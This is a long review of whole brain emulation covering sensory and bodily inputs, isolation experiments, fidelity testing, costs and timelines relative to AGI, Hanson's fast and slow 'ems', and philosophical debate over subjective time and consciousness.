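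Sandberg and Bostrom also use the brain's large-scale states as a criterion of success. The first running model on their scale, a "functional brain emulation", has to produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of its species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. Higher levels require the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then activity that resembles one particular person's brain more than anyone else's. An emulation could show recognisable deep sleep with hardly any body, because a deeply sleeping brain responds little to its senses. It would still be far from a person, since other mammals also have slow-wave sleep.

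### A body and somewhere to put it

The roadmap's main assumption about bodies, called brain-centredness, is that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the system into three programs. A brain emulator sends out motor signals, a body simulator turns them into movement and returns sensory signals, and an environment simulator works out what the body touches, sees and hears. A robot could replace the virtual body and world, with software to translate between nerve signals and motors.

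"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) distinguishes an adequate body or environment, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to act, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. According to the paper, the game engines of the time were probably adequate for testing. Simulated people might need a convincing world for their long-term mental health, since they could find an adequate one confining.

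The spinal cord shows how hard it can be to choose which parts to include. It has about 13.5 million neurons, a tiny fraction of the number in the brain, but its circuits for standing and stepping are flexible, and some of its neurons learn. If the builders scanned only the brain, they could attach a generic cord, but the emulation might spend months of its own time practically paralysed while the brain and cord adapted to each other. Scanning the person's own cord would add almost nothing to the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom raise a similar concern about the retina and the nerve clusters that regulate the organs.

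The next table lists the main inputs and the roadmap's figures for them. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second.

| Input | What the builders would have to simulate | Roadmap's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Light reaching each part of the retina | 30 updates a second, roughly 500 to 1,000 teraflops |
| Hearing | Sound waves and their echoes | Up to 16 teraflops for a space of 2 × 2 × 2 metres |
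| Touch | Forces and vibrations on the skin | Perhaps 1,000 or more updates a second |
| Balance | Fluid and gravity in the inner ear | Negligible |
| Smell | Chemicals drifting through the air | 350 active receptor genes |
| Body chemistry | Hormones, nutrients, salts and gases | 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, mostly changing over seconds or longer |

The estimate for sight is probably too high, because it assumes that the program draws whole pictures in fine detail, which the retina needs only at its centre. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that simulating a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred teraflops. At 500 teraflops, that is about 1/20,000 of the corrected figure for the computing a spiking brain model needs. A body with realistic muscles might add another hundred teraflops.

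No single update rate suits every sense. Eon's fly exchanged signals with its body 67 times a second. By these figures, that would be fast enough for sight but far too slow for realistic human touch. Delays also matter, because the fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond. An emulation spread over several data centres could match them in real time only if the centres were within 300 kilometres of one another.

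Simulating the inputs from inside the body takes little computing but requires much more knowledge of biology. The heart, lungs and gut send signals to the brain through nerves, and hormones reach it through the blood. An emulation would not need sugar or oxygen to keep running, but it would include copies of the neurons that monitor them. If its builders left the blood-sugar input at zero, those neurons would respond as if the person were starving. Builders therefore have to choose a value for each input of this kind, and a careless choice could make the emulated person feel ill.

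The builders of a brain emulation would also need to know how each chemical affects the brain. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, scientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom thought all of these interactions were probably crucial, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and consciousness. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that most brain models still left neuromodulation out.

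An emulation with a working body clock would need a daily cycle of light as well as images to look at. This cycle would be easy to simulate but also easy to forget. The human clock runs slightly longer than 24 hours on average, and light entering the eyes resets it each day. In many totally blind people the clock drifts, so they become sleepy at noon for part of each month.

### Volunteers in isolation

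Experiments on isolated volunteers come closest to testing what would happen if builders gave an emulation too little sensation or movement. Sandberg and Bostrom cite one such experiment to support their statement that people deprived of either develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. One of its researchers, the psychologist John Zubek, ran an isolation laboratory at the University of Manitoba. According to the magazine Canada's History, he experimented on more than 500 people over 15 years, keeping some in darkness and silence for up to two weeks and immobilising others in a coffin-like box.

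*Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972) reviews research on sensory deprivation, which began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal. Donald Hebb's group there paid people to lie in a soundproof cubicle for several days, wearing goggles that let in light but no shapes and listening to a constant dull sound. About two-thirds saw lights, dots or geometric patterns that were not there, and the remaining third saw whole scenes. They did worse on tests of thinking and were easier to sway with propaganda. Their alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly 8 to 12 hertz, slowed. When they came out, walls seemed to bulge and people to change size.

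Other laboratories could not reproduce those distortions of the outside world. Zubek's volunteers reported no important ones, even after 14 days. He suspected that an unusual combination of procedure, personality and motivation had produced the McGill results.

Several later findings seem more reliable. About a third of North American volunteers quit early, whether the planned stay was 2 days or 14. In Japanese studies lasting up to two days, hardly anyone quit, so endurance probably depends partly on what people think is expected of them. A week-long study in Manitoba measured stress hormones in 31 men. The 18 who finished produced no more adrenaline than men living normally. Among the 13 who quit, adrenaline rose sharply in those who stayed longest, but only after the second day.

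In another week-long experiment, volunteers exercised in the same monotonous conditions. They showed almost none of the usual problems with thinking and coordination, and their alpha rhythm slowed less than half as much as usual, but just as many of them quit.

These results suggest that a dull world would not cause a newly started emulation to break down. Most adults got through days without patterned sight or sound with fairly modest problems. Exercise protected them even though what they saw did not improve, so an emulation might do better with a crude world and a body to move in than with beautiful scenery and no limbs. The experiment cannot show why exercise helped, because exercise provides feedback from muscles and joints but also changes breathing, blood flow and hormones.

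We can learn much less from the experiments about a brain with no body at all, because every volunteer still had one. Even people floating in a tank of warm water, which nobody tolerated for much more than eight hours, still had a heartbeat and could hear themselves breathe. People with high spinal injuries come closer in one respect. They lose feeling in most of the body, often for decades, yet keep their memories and personalities. But their blood still carries hormones to the brain, and they can still see, hear, and feel touch on their faces. No human evidence shows what an adult brain would do if all of these signals stopped at once.

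### Would a virtual body be enough?

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that a copied mind would always need a body, though not necessarily a human one, because thinking is inseparable from the brain's machinery for dealing with the world. Many brain regions, including frontal regions involved in planning, contain maps of the body or the visual field. Early visual areas also take part in imagination and prediction, and the cerebellum, long known for controlling skilled movement, contributes to language and emotion. Linssen and Lemmens also argue that people understand metaphors such as stock prices "going up" because as children they watched things like the water level in a cup rise.

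Their evidence suggests only that engineers could not remove the body-related regions and keep the thinker intact. An emulation would contain those regions anyway, and anatomy alone cannot show whether they must keep receiving signals from a body. An adult who has seen water rise in a cup does not have to see it again to understand a rising price. The metaphor argument would be stronger for a mind grown in software from a simulated embryo, a possibility Linssen and Lemmens mention, because such a mind would have no earlier life to draw on.

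They do not think the body has to be physical. The brain receives nerve signals from the eyes, not light, so software or a robot could send it the same signals. They note that people who steer a robot while seeing through its camera soon feel that they are where the robot is. If someone holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin responds as it would to a threat to their own body. Delays weaken this feeling, as do conflicts between the senses, such as when an object appears in one place but feels as if it is in another. A very unfamiliar body could also be a problem, because people lack the nerve circuits that snakes use to slither and crows use to fly.

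The robot experiments are encouraging for sight and movement, but the operators kept their own hearts, lungs and hormones throughout. Linssen and Lemmens also call the code in the body's outer nerves simple and well understood, which seems optimistic, since today's artificial limbs restore only rough sensations. Hormones do not arrive as nerve signals, so a virtual body would need a separate chemical link to the brain. Lifelike movement would not prove that the signals were reaching the right neurons, as the worm-brained fly showed. A virtual body may well be enough, but it would have to include a good deal of physiology that is not visible from the outside.

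### Deciding what to leave out

No one has a complete list of the details that matter. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a minimal brain emulation as one that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of their synapses, includes different cell types and runs at the timescale of spikes. The neurons can be as simple as the fly's. Schons argues that any viable emulation must also include hormones or similar systems, some cells that are not neurons, and changes in wiring as the brain learns.

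Linssen and Koene would settle such questions by testing how closely an emulation matches the original person. Tests of the network would compare firing rates, the gaps between spikes, how closely neurons fire together and how they respond to stimuli. Tests of the person would include mazes, memory tasks, manual skills and questions about private memories. The emulation should match the original rather than get the best possible score, so if the original person has dyslexia, the copy should have it too.

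A builder could run the same emulation with two different time steps and compare the results. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, so if no test detects a difference, the longer step is the better choice. The same comparison works for the number of compartments in each neuron, or for numerical precision, which ranges from 64 bits down to 8 or 1 in existing models. It would also work for a sense or a hormone.

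Testing details one at a time could miss how they combine. Linssen and Koene compare the problem to the genetics of intelligence, where researchers have found hundreds of variants that each have a tiny effect. Some chemical details do matter individually, such as a common variant that alters an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain, which studies have linked to working memory. Linssen and Koene also concede that there is no agreed set of tests, that scientists cannot generally read meaning from neural spikes, and that even an emulation that passed every test might not be faithful.

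Testing soon after the upload, as they suggest, could also miss errors in hormones, sleep or long-term learning, which might not show for days or months. They suggest testing early because life as an emulation will change a person even if the copy has no errors. An emulation could still do well on a test of attention on its first morning and be in serious trouble a week later. In Zubek's study, the adrenaline of the men who gave up late did not rise until after the second day.

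If emulations can suffer, an emulated person might also suffer in each failed test. Linssen and Koene warn that poor emulations could develop mental disorders that do not exist in nature. This is a good reason to start with animals, though experiments on worms and flies may also raise moral questions. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording activity, mapping wiring and measuring molecules in the same individual worms, fish and flies, then finding out which details a faithful model needs. That should help identify which details of synapses and neuromodulators matter, but it will not show which details preserve a human personality.

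### Cost and timing

The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. They identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and had fully checked 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their preprint. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate on their website, which revises some of the preprint's figures, that a whole-brain scan would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, or more than a billion terabytes. Running the model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations a second, the same as the corrected 2008 estimate. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

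The price of computing power has fallen more slowly than in the roadmap's more hopeful forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a million dollars might buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, or by 2042 on a more cautious trend. Frontier, the first American supercomputer to pass that mark on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022 and cost around $600 million. But the lack of data is now a bigger obstacle than the hardware. Schons thinks 20,000 graphics processors could slowly run a very simple model of a human brain, but nobody knows what numbers to put into it.

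If emulation succeeds first in a fish or an insect, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation to arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion. A human emulation would follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he admits it could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. The human emulation would probably combine data from many people, so it might behave like a typical human but would not be a copy of anyone. Because this combined brain would never have had a body, its builders would have to decide what kind to give it.

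Those dates are probably too late to affect the arrival of AGI, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) argues. The paper forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even if AGI then took over the research, someone would still have to test the process on mice, then preserve, slice, expand and photograph a human brain. The paper estimates that this would take at least about six months, and probably more than a year. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up the whole process, because much of it depends on chemistry and the physical handling of tissue.

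The post's other objection is cost. One emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, mostly to hold its synapses in memory. With 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each, it would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a skilled employee. One per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2026 could run only about 20 emulations. The author therefore sees a use for them mainly if governments halt AI development and wait.

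The post also estimates the effect of early funding. It assumes a 1% chance that emulations prove useful and the world agrees to a halt, a 0.3% chance that an extra $100 million makes them arrive just in time, and a reduction in existential risk of ten percentage points if they do. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points. All three numbers are guesses, and the author worked out many of the estimates with help from Anthropic's Claude, so the result is only a rough illustration. The conclusion that AGI will come first is much safer because it does not depend on these numbers, and it would hold even if Schons's date for a human emulation were ten years too late.

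For the same reason, a trusted human mind to help oversee AI, the advantage people most often hope for, may be especially hard to get. The post's author thinks engineers can probably reproduce the brain's fast signalling, but is much less confident that they can reproduce the slow changes that sleep, stress, hormones and learning cause. An emulation with small errors in these changes could resemble someone who had taken the wrong medication for months. It might answer questions sensibly for an hour, but over a year of overseeing AI, those errors could change its judgement.

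## Emulations that run faster or slower than a brain

Cost estimates for a human emulation usually assume that it thinks at the pace of a living person, but it could run faster or slower. Its speed would depend on the computer running it, rather than on brain chemistry and how fast signals travel along nerves. Its owner could therefore choose its subjective speed, which is how much mental activity it gets through per second of outside time, relative to a human brain.

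In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagined a society of brain emulations, or "ems", running at many different speeds. In his terms, a kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at one-thousandth of it.

### What speed costs

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. He expects this because a brain consists of very many slow parts working at the same time. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles, so one chip can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the em's speed, the owner buys twice as many chips and gives each one half as many neurons, so the price of an hour of the em's own time stays the same.

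One kilo-em would therefore cost about as much as 1,000 copies running at human speed, and would do the same total amount of thinking. The copies could handle 1,000 separate tasks at once, while the kilo-em would be better at long jobs in which each step depends on the one before. So Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, and suggests that a very fast em might spend its whole subjective life building one software system.

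The proportion cannot hold at every speed. A model of spiking neurons needs about 1,000 updates for each second of brain time, so at a million times human speed it would need one every nanosecond, in which a modern processor completes only a few cycles. Signals would also have to cross the machine in a nanosecond, a millionth of the time they take to cross a brain. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the machine could be no wider than that. At 1,000 times human speed it could be up to 300 metres wide, but simulating the spikes would take about 10²² operations a second. That would require roughly ten million of today's Nvidia H100 processors, which would draw about seven gigawatts. Hanson's scenario needs far cheaper computing, which he thinks might take a century.

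The cost of memory limits how slowly an emulation can usefully run. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulation running at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory to store its brain. Once memory makes up most of the cost, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Using prices of the time, Hanson estimated that the slowest worthwhile speed was between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At that middle speed, an emulation running since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

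The memory limit may come much sooner on present hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that most of an emulation's processors would be needed only to store its synapses. If so, slowing the emulation down would save little money unless its owner also moved the synapses to cheaper, slower storage.

### A body the right size

A limb is hard to control if the mind reacts much faster or slower than the limb's natural period, the time it takes to spring back and forth. For limbs of the same shape and material, this period is proportional to length. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human's (a "kilo-em") therefore suits a body 1,000 times shorter, or 1.7 millimetres for a 1.7-metre person. Hanson rounds this to a millimetre. In a full-sized body, a kilo-em would take more than eight subjective minutes to reach for a cup.

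Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger to such a small body. A person falls their own height in about 0.6 seconds. The tiny body would take 0.019 seconds, which a kilo-em would experience as 19 seconds, so gravity would seem a thousandth as strong.

The simple rule about body size is less reliable for walking, because people partly let their legs swing like pendulums, and a pendulum's period shrinks only with the square root of its length. A leg 1,000 times shorter would swing about 32 times faster, which is far too slow for a kilo-em. Real animals of this size are also far too slow. A fruit fly, a few millimetres long, steps only about ten times as often as a person. A kilo-em's body would need stiff, powerful legs and some way to cling to the ground.

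Its eyes would be a worse problem. A pupil 1,000 times smaller than a person's would be about three thousandths of a millimetre wide. Light spreads out so much through a hole that small that the eye could not separate two points less than about 13 degrees apart, which is wider than a fist held at arm's length. To see well, the em would need eyes far too large for its body, or cameras elsewhere. The brain's hardware would not fit inside the body either, so it would have to be nearby and control the body remotely.

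### Who can meet whom

According to Hanson, ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to a light. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, would take 0.2 milliseconds of outside time. Light travels 60 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip to someone 30 kilometres away. Hanson gives a distance of 15 kilometres, which fits a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the 30 kilometres to 20.

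| Subjective speed | Outside time for a 0.2-second reaction | Greatest distance for a meeting without noticeable delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth of human speed | 200 seconds | 30 million km |
| Human speed | 0.2 seconds | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 0.2 milliseconds | 30 km |
| 1 million times | 0.2 microseconds | 30 metres |

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so an em at human speed could in principle talk to anyone on the planet. A milli-em could hold a conversation with someone on the Moon. At a million times human speed, talking to someone on the far side of the Earth would be more like exchanging letters. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* notes that light takes 2/15 of a second to go round the planet, which such a mind would experience as 37 hours, and raises the question of how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks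 up into smaller ones.

Differences in speed would separate ems even when they were physically close. Hanson expects ems to settle at a few common speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and thinks cities may divide into regions by speed. Ems even one step apart would find conversation difficult, because a word that took the slower speaker 0.3 seconds to say would last 2.4 seconds for the faster listener.

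### An ordinary day at 1,000 times human speed

Hanson thinks a typical em would run at the speed of a kilo-em. The next table shows how long some everyday events would seem to last for an em at that speed.

| Event | Outside time | Time for the kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| One frame of video at 60 frames a second | 17 milliseconds | 17 seconds |
| A spoken word | About 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| One beat of a resting human heart | About 0.9 seconds | 14 minutes |
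| An eight-hour working day | 8 hours | 11 months |
| A year | 1 year | 1,000 years |

The word would be inaudible to the kilo-em, not just slow. A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz would reach it as a vibration of 0.2 hertz, far below the roughly 20 hertz where human hearing begins. The world would also look dark to it, since only a thousandth as much light would reach its eyes in each subjective second. A well-lit office would look only a little brighter than a landscape under a full moon.

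Much of a kilo-em's work would involve waiting. If a laboratory had to grow cells for a day, the wait would feel like almost three years to the kilo-em. Hanson says that running fast should not add much to economic growth, though he expects an em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as machines. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2016, thought that forecast absurd. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce resources, and added that biological humans, working at their usual pace, would have to do any crucial job that ems did badly.

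Caplan also argued that speed undermines Hanson's hope that people could live safely on their investments. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40% in every human year. That figure implies about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be 18%. The 0.5% is a guess, but even a low risk per generation adds up when dozens of generations of ems pass in a human year.

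### Why the em would notice nothing from the inside

All of this strangeness would come from outside the em's mind. The rule in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation does not specify how long a step takes, so if the inputs arrive at the same steps, the em passes through the same states in the same order at any speed. The fly's brain model works the same way. If an engineer divided all its time constants and delays by 1,000 and sent in the input spikes 1,000 times faster, the neurons would fire in the same pattern.

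The em's rhythms would also stay in proportion to one another. At 1,000 times human speed, a 40-hertz brain wave would run at 40,000 hertz by an outside clock, and a 90-minute sleep cycle would take 5.4 seconds. Each sleep cycle would still contain 216,000 waves. An em that timed its heartbeat against a virtual clock would get a normal result, because both would have sped up equally.

*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) states the slow version of this principle as a lemma: a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents can be arbitrarily slow. The agents can judge time only by other events in their simulated world, so they cannot detect how slowly the computer runs. Even a wind-driven machine that ticked boxes on a long tape could run the simulation. The lemma is convincing about what the agents could detect, but it assumes that they are conscious.

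The principle requires everything to change speed together. If the builders sped up the brain but not its simulated body, the em would feel its heart beat once every 14 minutes. Signals from the outside world would also seem too slow. Isolation would quickly become dangerous, because 20 minutes without input would feel like the two weeks that some of Zubek's volunteers spent in darkness and silence.

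A virtual world running at the em's own speed would solve most of this. By the roadmap's figures, it would still use only a tiny share of the total computing power, since the amount used for the brain would rise by the same factor. However, in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, a 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson warned that people easily underestimate the resources needed for a vivid, natural-looking world that many minds share. He also thought that its inhabitants would be uncomfortable knowing it was not real.

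Faster sensors would help with jobs in the physical world. Cameras that take 60,000 frames a second already exist, and one would give a kilo-em smooth video. But the em would see the world in slow motion and would still wait what felt like five minutes for each word a person spoke. To have a normal conversation, it would have to slow down, which Hanson says ems could do by changing hardware. During an hour's meeting at human speed, its kilo-em colleagues would live through about six weeks.

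An emulation could be competent and faithful to the original person at any speed its hardware could reach, provided its inputs matched that speed. A fast copy connected to an ordinary room would soon diverge from the original, because it would spend years of its own time in conditions no person has ever faced.

### Does a faster mind have more experience?

Hanson says his book sets aside the philosophy of mind. Caplan replied that Hanson only pretends to set it aside, and that the whole book tacitly assumes ems are as human as anyone else. In the comments, a reader suggested that engineers could remove an em's self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that engineers could remove without breaking the rest.

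If ems are conscious, their speed may matter a great deal morally. Suppose a kilo-em has a headache for one hour of outside time, and in that hour thinks and complains as much as a person would in 1,000 hours. It could have suffered one hour's worth of pain or about six weeks' worth.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, hold that subjective time is the right measure of goods like a longer life. They expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Such a mind could gain thousands of subjective years from one calendar year of support, so it might have a much stronger claim to resources than a person, who would gain only one. Speed could also matter in politics. Hanson thinks that giving every emulation one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require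 intrusive monitoring.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), doubts that subjective time matters in itself. He first distinguishes how long an experience feels from how long someone believes it lasted. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but always thought it was five is no better off for the mistake. If subjective time matters, it must be because of how the experience feels, so he examines two theories of what that feeling is.

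One theory is that time feels slow when people notice they are thinking faster than events unfold, as drivers often report after a crash. If so, a kilo-em watching a human street would feel time pass slowly, but a kilo-em in an equally fast virtual world would not. It would be odd if a headache amounted to six weeks of suffering only for the em watching the street. This supports Mogensen's view that the relative speed of thought does not in itself make a pain better or worse. Racing thoughts might make a pain more intense without making it last longer.

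The other theory divides experience into short frames, like a film, and treats each frame as one unit of felt time. Some evidence for frames is that people watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film. A kilo-em would have 1,000 times as many frames an hour as a person, but Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. Eight hours of pain would surely be worse than one second even for a mind whose experience flowed continuously, without frames.

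He considers the possibility that people are briefly unconscious between frames, so that a faster frame rate fills more of each hour with pain. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing every gap multiplies the time spent in pain by 1 + y/x. For pain to become 1,000 times worse, the gaps would have to take up 99.9% of a person's waking life. The idea helps even less with emulations, because speeding up the whole brain would shrink the frames and gaps together, leaving the share of each hour spent in pain unchanged.

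### Replaying the same life

Many people find a different argument more persuasive. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record all the neural activity in a woman's life, and that after her death engineers replay it on computers, once over decades and once in less than an hour. If both replays produce the same experiences, it seems natural to say that they contain the same amount of happiness and suffering.

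Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that the replays are conscious, but not that they are equally good or bad. Those who think they are equal say that nobody living through one replay could tell it from the others. He replies that this depends on which moments they compare. After five minutes on an outside clock, the replays have reached very different points in the woman's life. If supporters instead match the moments by subjective time, they assume what they are trying to prove.

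They could allow any way of matching the moments, but Mogensen has a counterexample. A mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two. Each moment t in the first experience matches the moment 2t in the second, and no matched pair differs, yet the second experience still seems worse.

The example is weaker than it looks against functionalists, who hold that a mind's experience depends on its processing. A functionalist can agree that the second mind suffers more if it goes through twice as many steps. But if it goes through the same steps at half the speed, a functionalist will deny that it suffers more, so the example only restates the disagreement.

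Measuring welfare by clock time also has strange results. An owner could double the suffering in a replay by running it on a chip half as fast, though nothing the woman said or thought would change. At the slowest worthwhile speed in Hanson's middle estimate, the money that runs one em at human speed could run about five billion. By clock time, they would together have five billion hours of experience every hour, though each would do less thinking in that hour than a human brain does in a millionth of a second.

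Mogensen is not committed to that result. In an earlier version of the article, *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), he said he was not making a positive case for clock time, though he found it more plausible than it first seems. He also gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that a longer pain is usually worse because of some deeper property of the experience. Nobody has identified that property. Counting steps avoids these strange results for replays of one life, but it offers no obvious way to compare an emulation with a mind built differently, because each step may do more or less processing.

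### A computation paused for a thousand years

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a harder case from Derek Shiller, in which someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later. The experience might last for the whole gap, or the subject might feel nothing during that time.

A functionalist would normally say that the em feels nothing during the pause. The computer performs no steps in that time, and the first state after the pause follows from the last state before it just as it would have without a break. The em would finish its thought and learn only from the outside world that a thousand years had passed. As a partial precedent, surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the blood flow for 20 minutes or more, while the brain shows no measurable electrical activity, and most patients wake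 with their memories and personality intact. But these patients are already unconscious when the activity stops, so their recovery cannot show what happens to an experience that is interrupted partway through.

The functionalist answer is hardest to accept when the pause interrupts a single moment of experience. If that moment takes 100 steps and the pause comes after the fiftieth, half of the feeling occurs in one millennium and half in another. Vasco, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects functionalism over a similar case. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, people could carry it out with pen and paper over 1,000 years and produce one moment of somebody's experience. Vasco cannot see how a set of simple logical operations could be conscious.

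The picture of one person calculating an emulation on paper understates the scale. Simulating one second of a simple spiking brain model takes about 10¹⁹ operations, so finishing it in 1,000 years would take more than 300 million people, each doing one operation every second without a break. Few people have clear intuitions about what such a system could feel. The objection still stands in principle, because functionalism implies that the calculation on paper would produce feelings, and nobody has explained how.

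The alternative is to make physical timing a requirement for consciousness. Campero and colleagues cite Ritchie and Klein, who argue that in real-time computing the correct timing is part of the task. A program that predicts where a ball will land fails if it finishes after the ball lands. Mogensen notes that standard models of computation specify the order of steps but not how long they take. Because experience unfolds in time, he thinks a model without time is probably incomplete. Campero and colleagues regard a timing requirement as more a refinement of functionalism than a rejection of it, and it would not rule out conscious computers.

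*Causal Event Networks* (2014) goes further and proposes that consciousness needs a minimum density of computation in space and time. Speeding up a conscious machine would do no harm, but slowing it enough, or leaving long gaps between bursts of activity, would end its experience. This would give a simple answer to the cases of the thousand-year pause and the five billion slow ems.

It is hard to explain why a mind's speed relative to outside time should matter if it has no contact with the outside world. In the ball example, the program only has to keep up with the ball, so a slow em could catch a virtual ball in an equally slow virtual world. If consciousness faded below some speed, the em would still describe its vivid experiences in the same words, and nothing in its brain would register the loss. A defender of a minimum speed would therefore need evidence other than the em's behaviour.

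Pauses are also a normal part of computing. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that the clusters running language models often interweave the computations for many conversations. If emulations shared hardware this way, each would stop and start constantly. A theory on which any gap ended an experience would then make an emulation's consciousness depend on how busy the computer was. Asking the emulation would not help test the theory, since it would give the same answer on a busy machine as on an idle one.

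## Connectomics as a source of designs for AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that borrowing the brain's methods for a designed AI would take much less knowledge of the brain than emulating it would. Borrowing them would also let engineers choose which of the brain's senses and rhythms to keep.

### Copying what a circuit does

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes notes that biologists have long had the wiring diagram of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters, but still cannot fully explain how it works. Yet its job is just to produce a rhythm, which he could program in one line of Python. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code to do the same. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the brain's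 folded outer layer. But an instinct in the brainstem may have no simple description, because it might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others.

People who hope to emulate a brain by simulating each neuron, without understanding the whole, cannot use this shortcut. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes explains why he is pessimistic about that plan. One of his examples is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that fire together every few minutes during suckling, each time releasing a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow. Physiologists took about twenty years to explain the pulses from the properties of the cells, partly because the cells release chemicals from branches that normally receive signals. A programmer who wanted only the pulses could write a rule that releases oxytocin every few minutes during suckling.

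Slow processes are especially easy to miss. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting a new food will learn to avoid it. The taste sets off two chemical processes in the insular cortex, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. If a laboratory assumed these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input, it would be unable to make sense of its measurements, and a simulation based on them would fail for no obvious reason.

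Hanson is more hopeful. In a passage Byrnes quotes, he argues that brain cells evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Scientists could then copy the signal processing cell by cell, as they have already done in artificial ears. But an artificial ear sends its crude signals to a living brain that learns to interpret them, so its success does not show how exactly a neuron must be copied.

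If Byrnes is right, anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it also knows enough to build a brain-like AGI that isn't a copy of a particular person. He still wants a human connectome, because emulation needs one under either plan and he expects it to be the slow, expensive step. If the connectome were ready first, emulations might exist for up to a couple of years before anyone built the designed AGI.

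The designed version should need far less computation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes compares running a designed AI to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, and running an emulation to simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator while it multiplies them. He thinks 10¹⁴ operations a second would be more than enough for human-level AGI, which is a hundred-thousandth of the usual figure for an emulation. Much of this difference is because Byrnes counts an operation only when a spike crosses a synapse, instead of updating every connection 1,000 times a second. He thinks rewriting the brain's methods as efficient code would cut his figure by perhaps another factor of 100, but he doesn't justify that number.

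### What learning and instinct need from the senses

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part is useful before it learns anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of an online series that he revised in January 2026, he argues that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, like an untrained neural network. Genes supply their learning rules and general layout, but experience has to supply the content. He calls these parts, which make up more than 90% of the brain, the Learning Subsystem. He calls the brainstem and hypothalamus, which work from birth, the Steering Subsystem because they send the rewards and other signals that guide the rest.

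One argument for this division is that areas of cortex with very different jobs, such as vision and language, have a similar structure. That would make sense if they all ran much the same learning method on different inputs. Another is that some parts of the brain appear to mix their inputs at random, so later stages have to learn what the mixtures mean. Steven Pinker and many other evolutionary psychologists would disagree, because they think the cortex contains inherited, specialised modules. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is weaker support than an experiment, since he judges the explanations himself.

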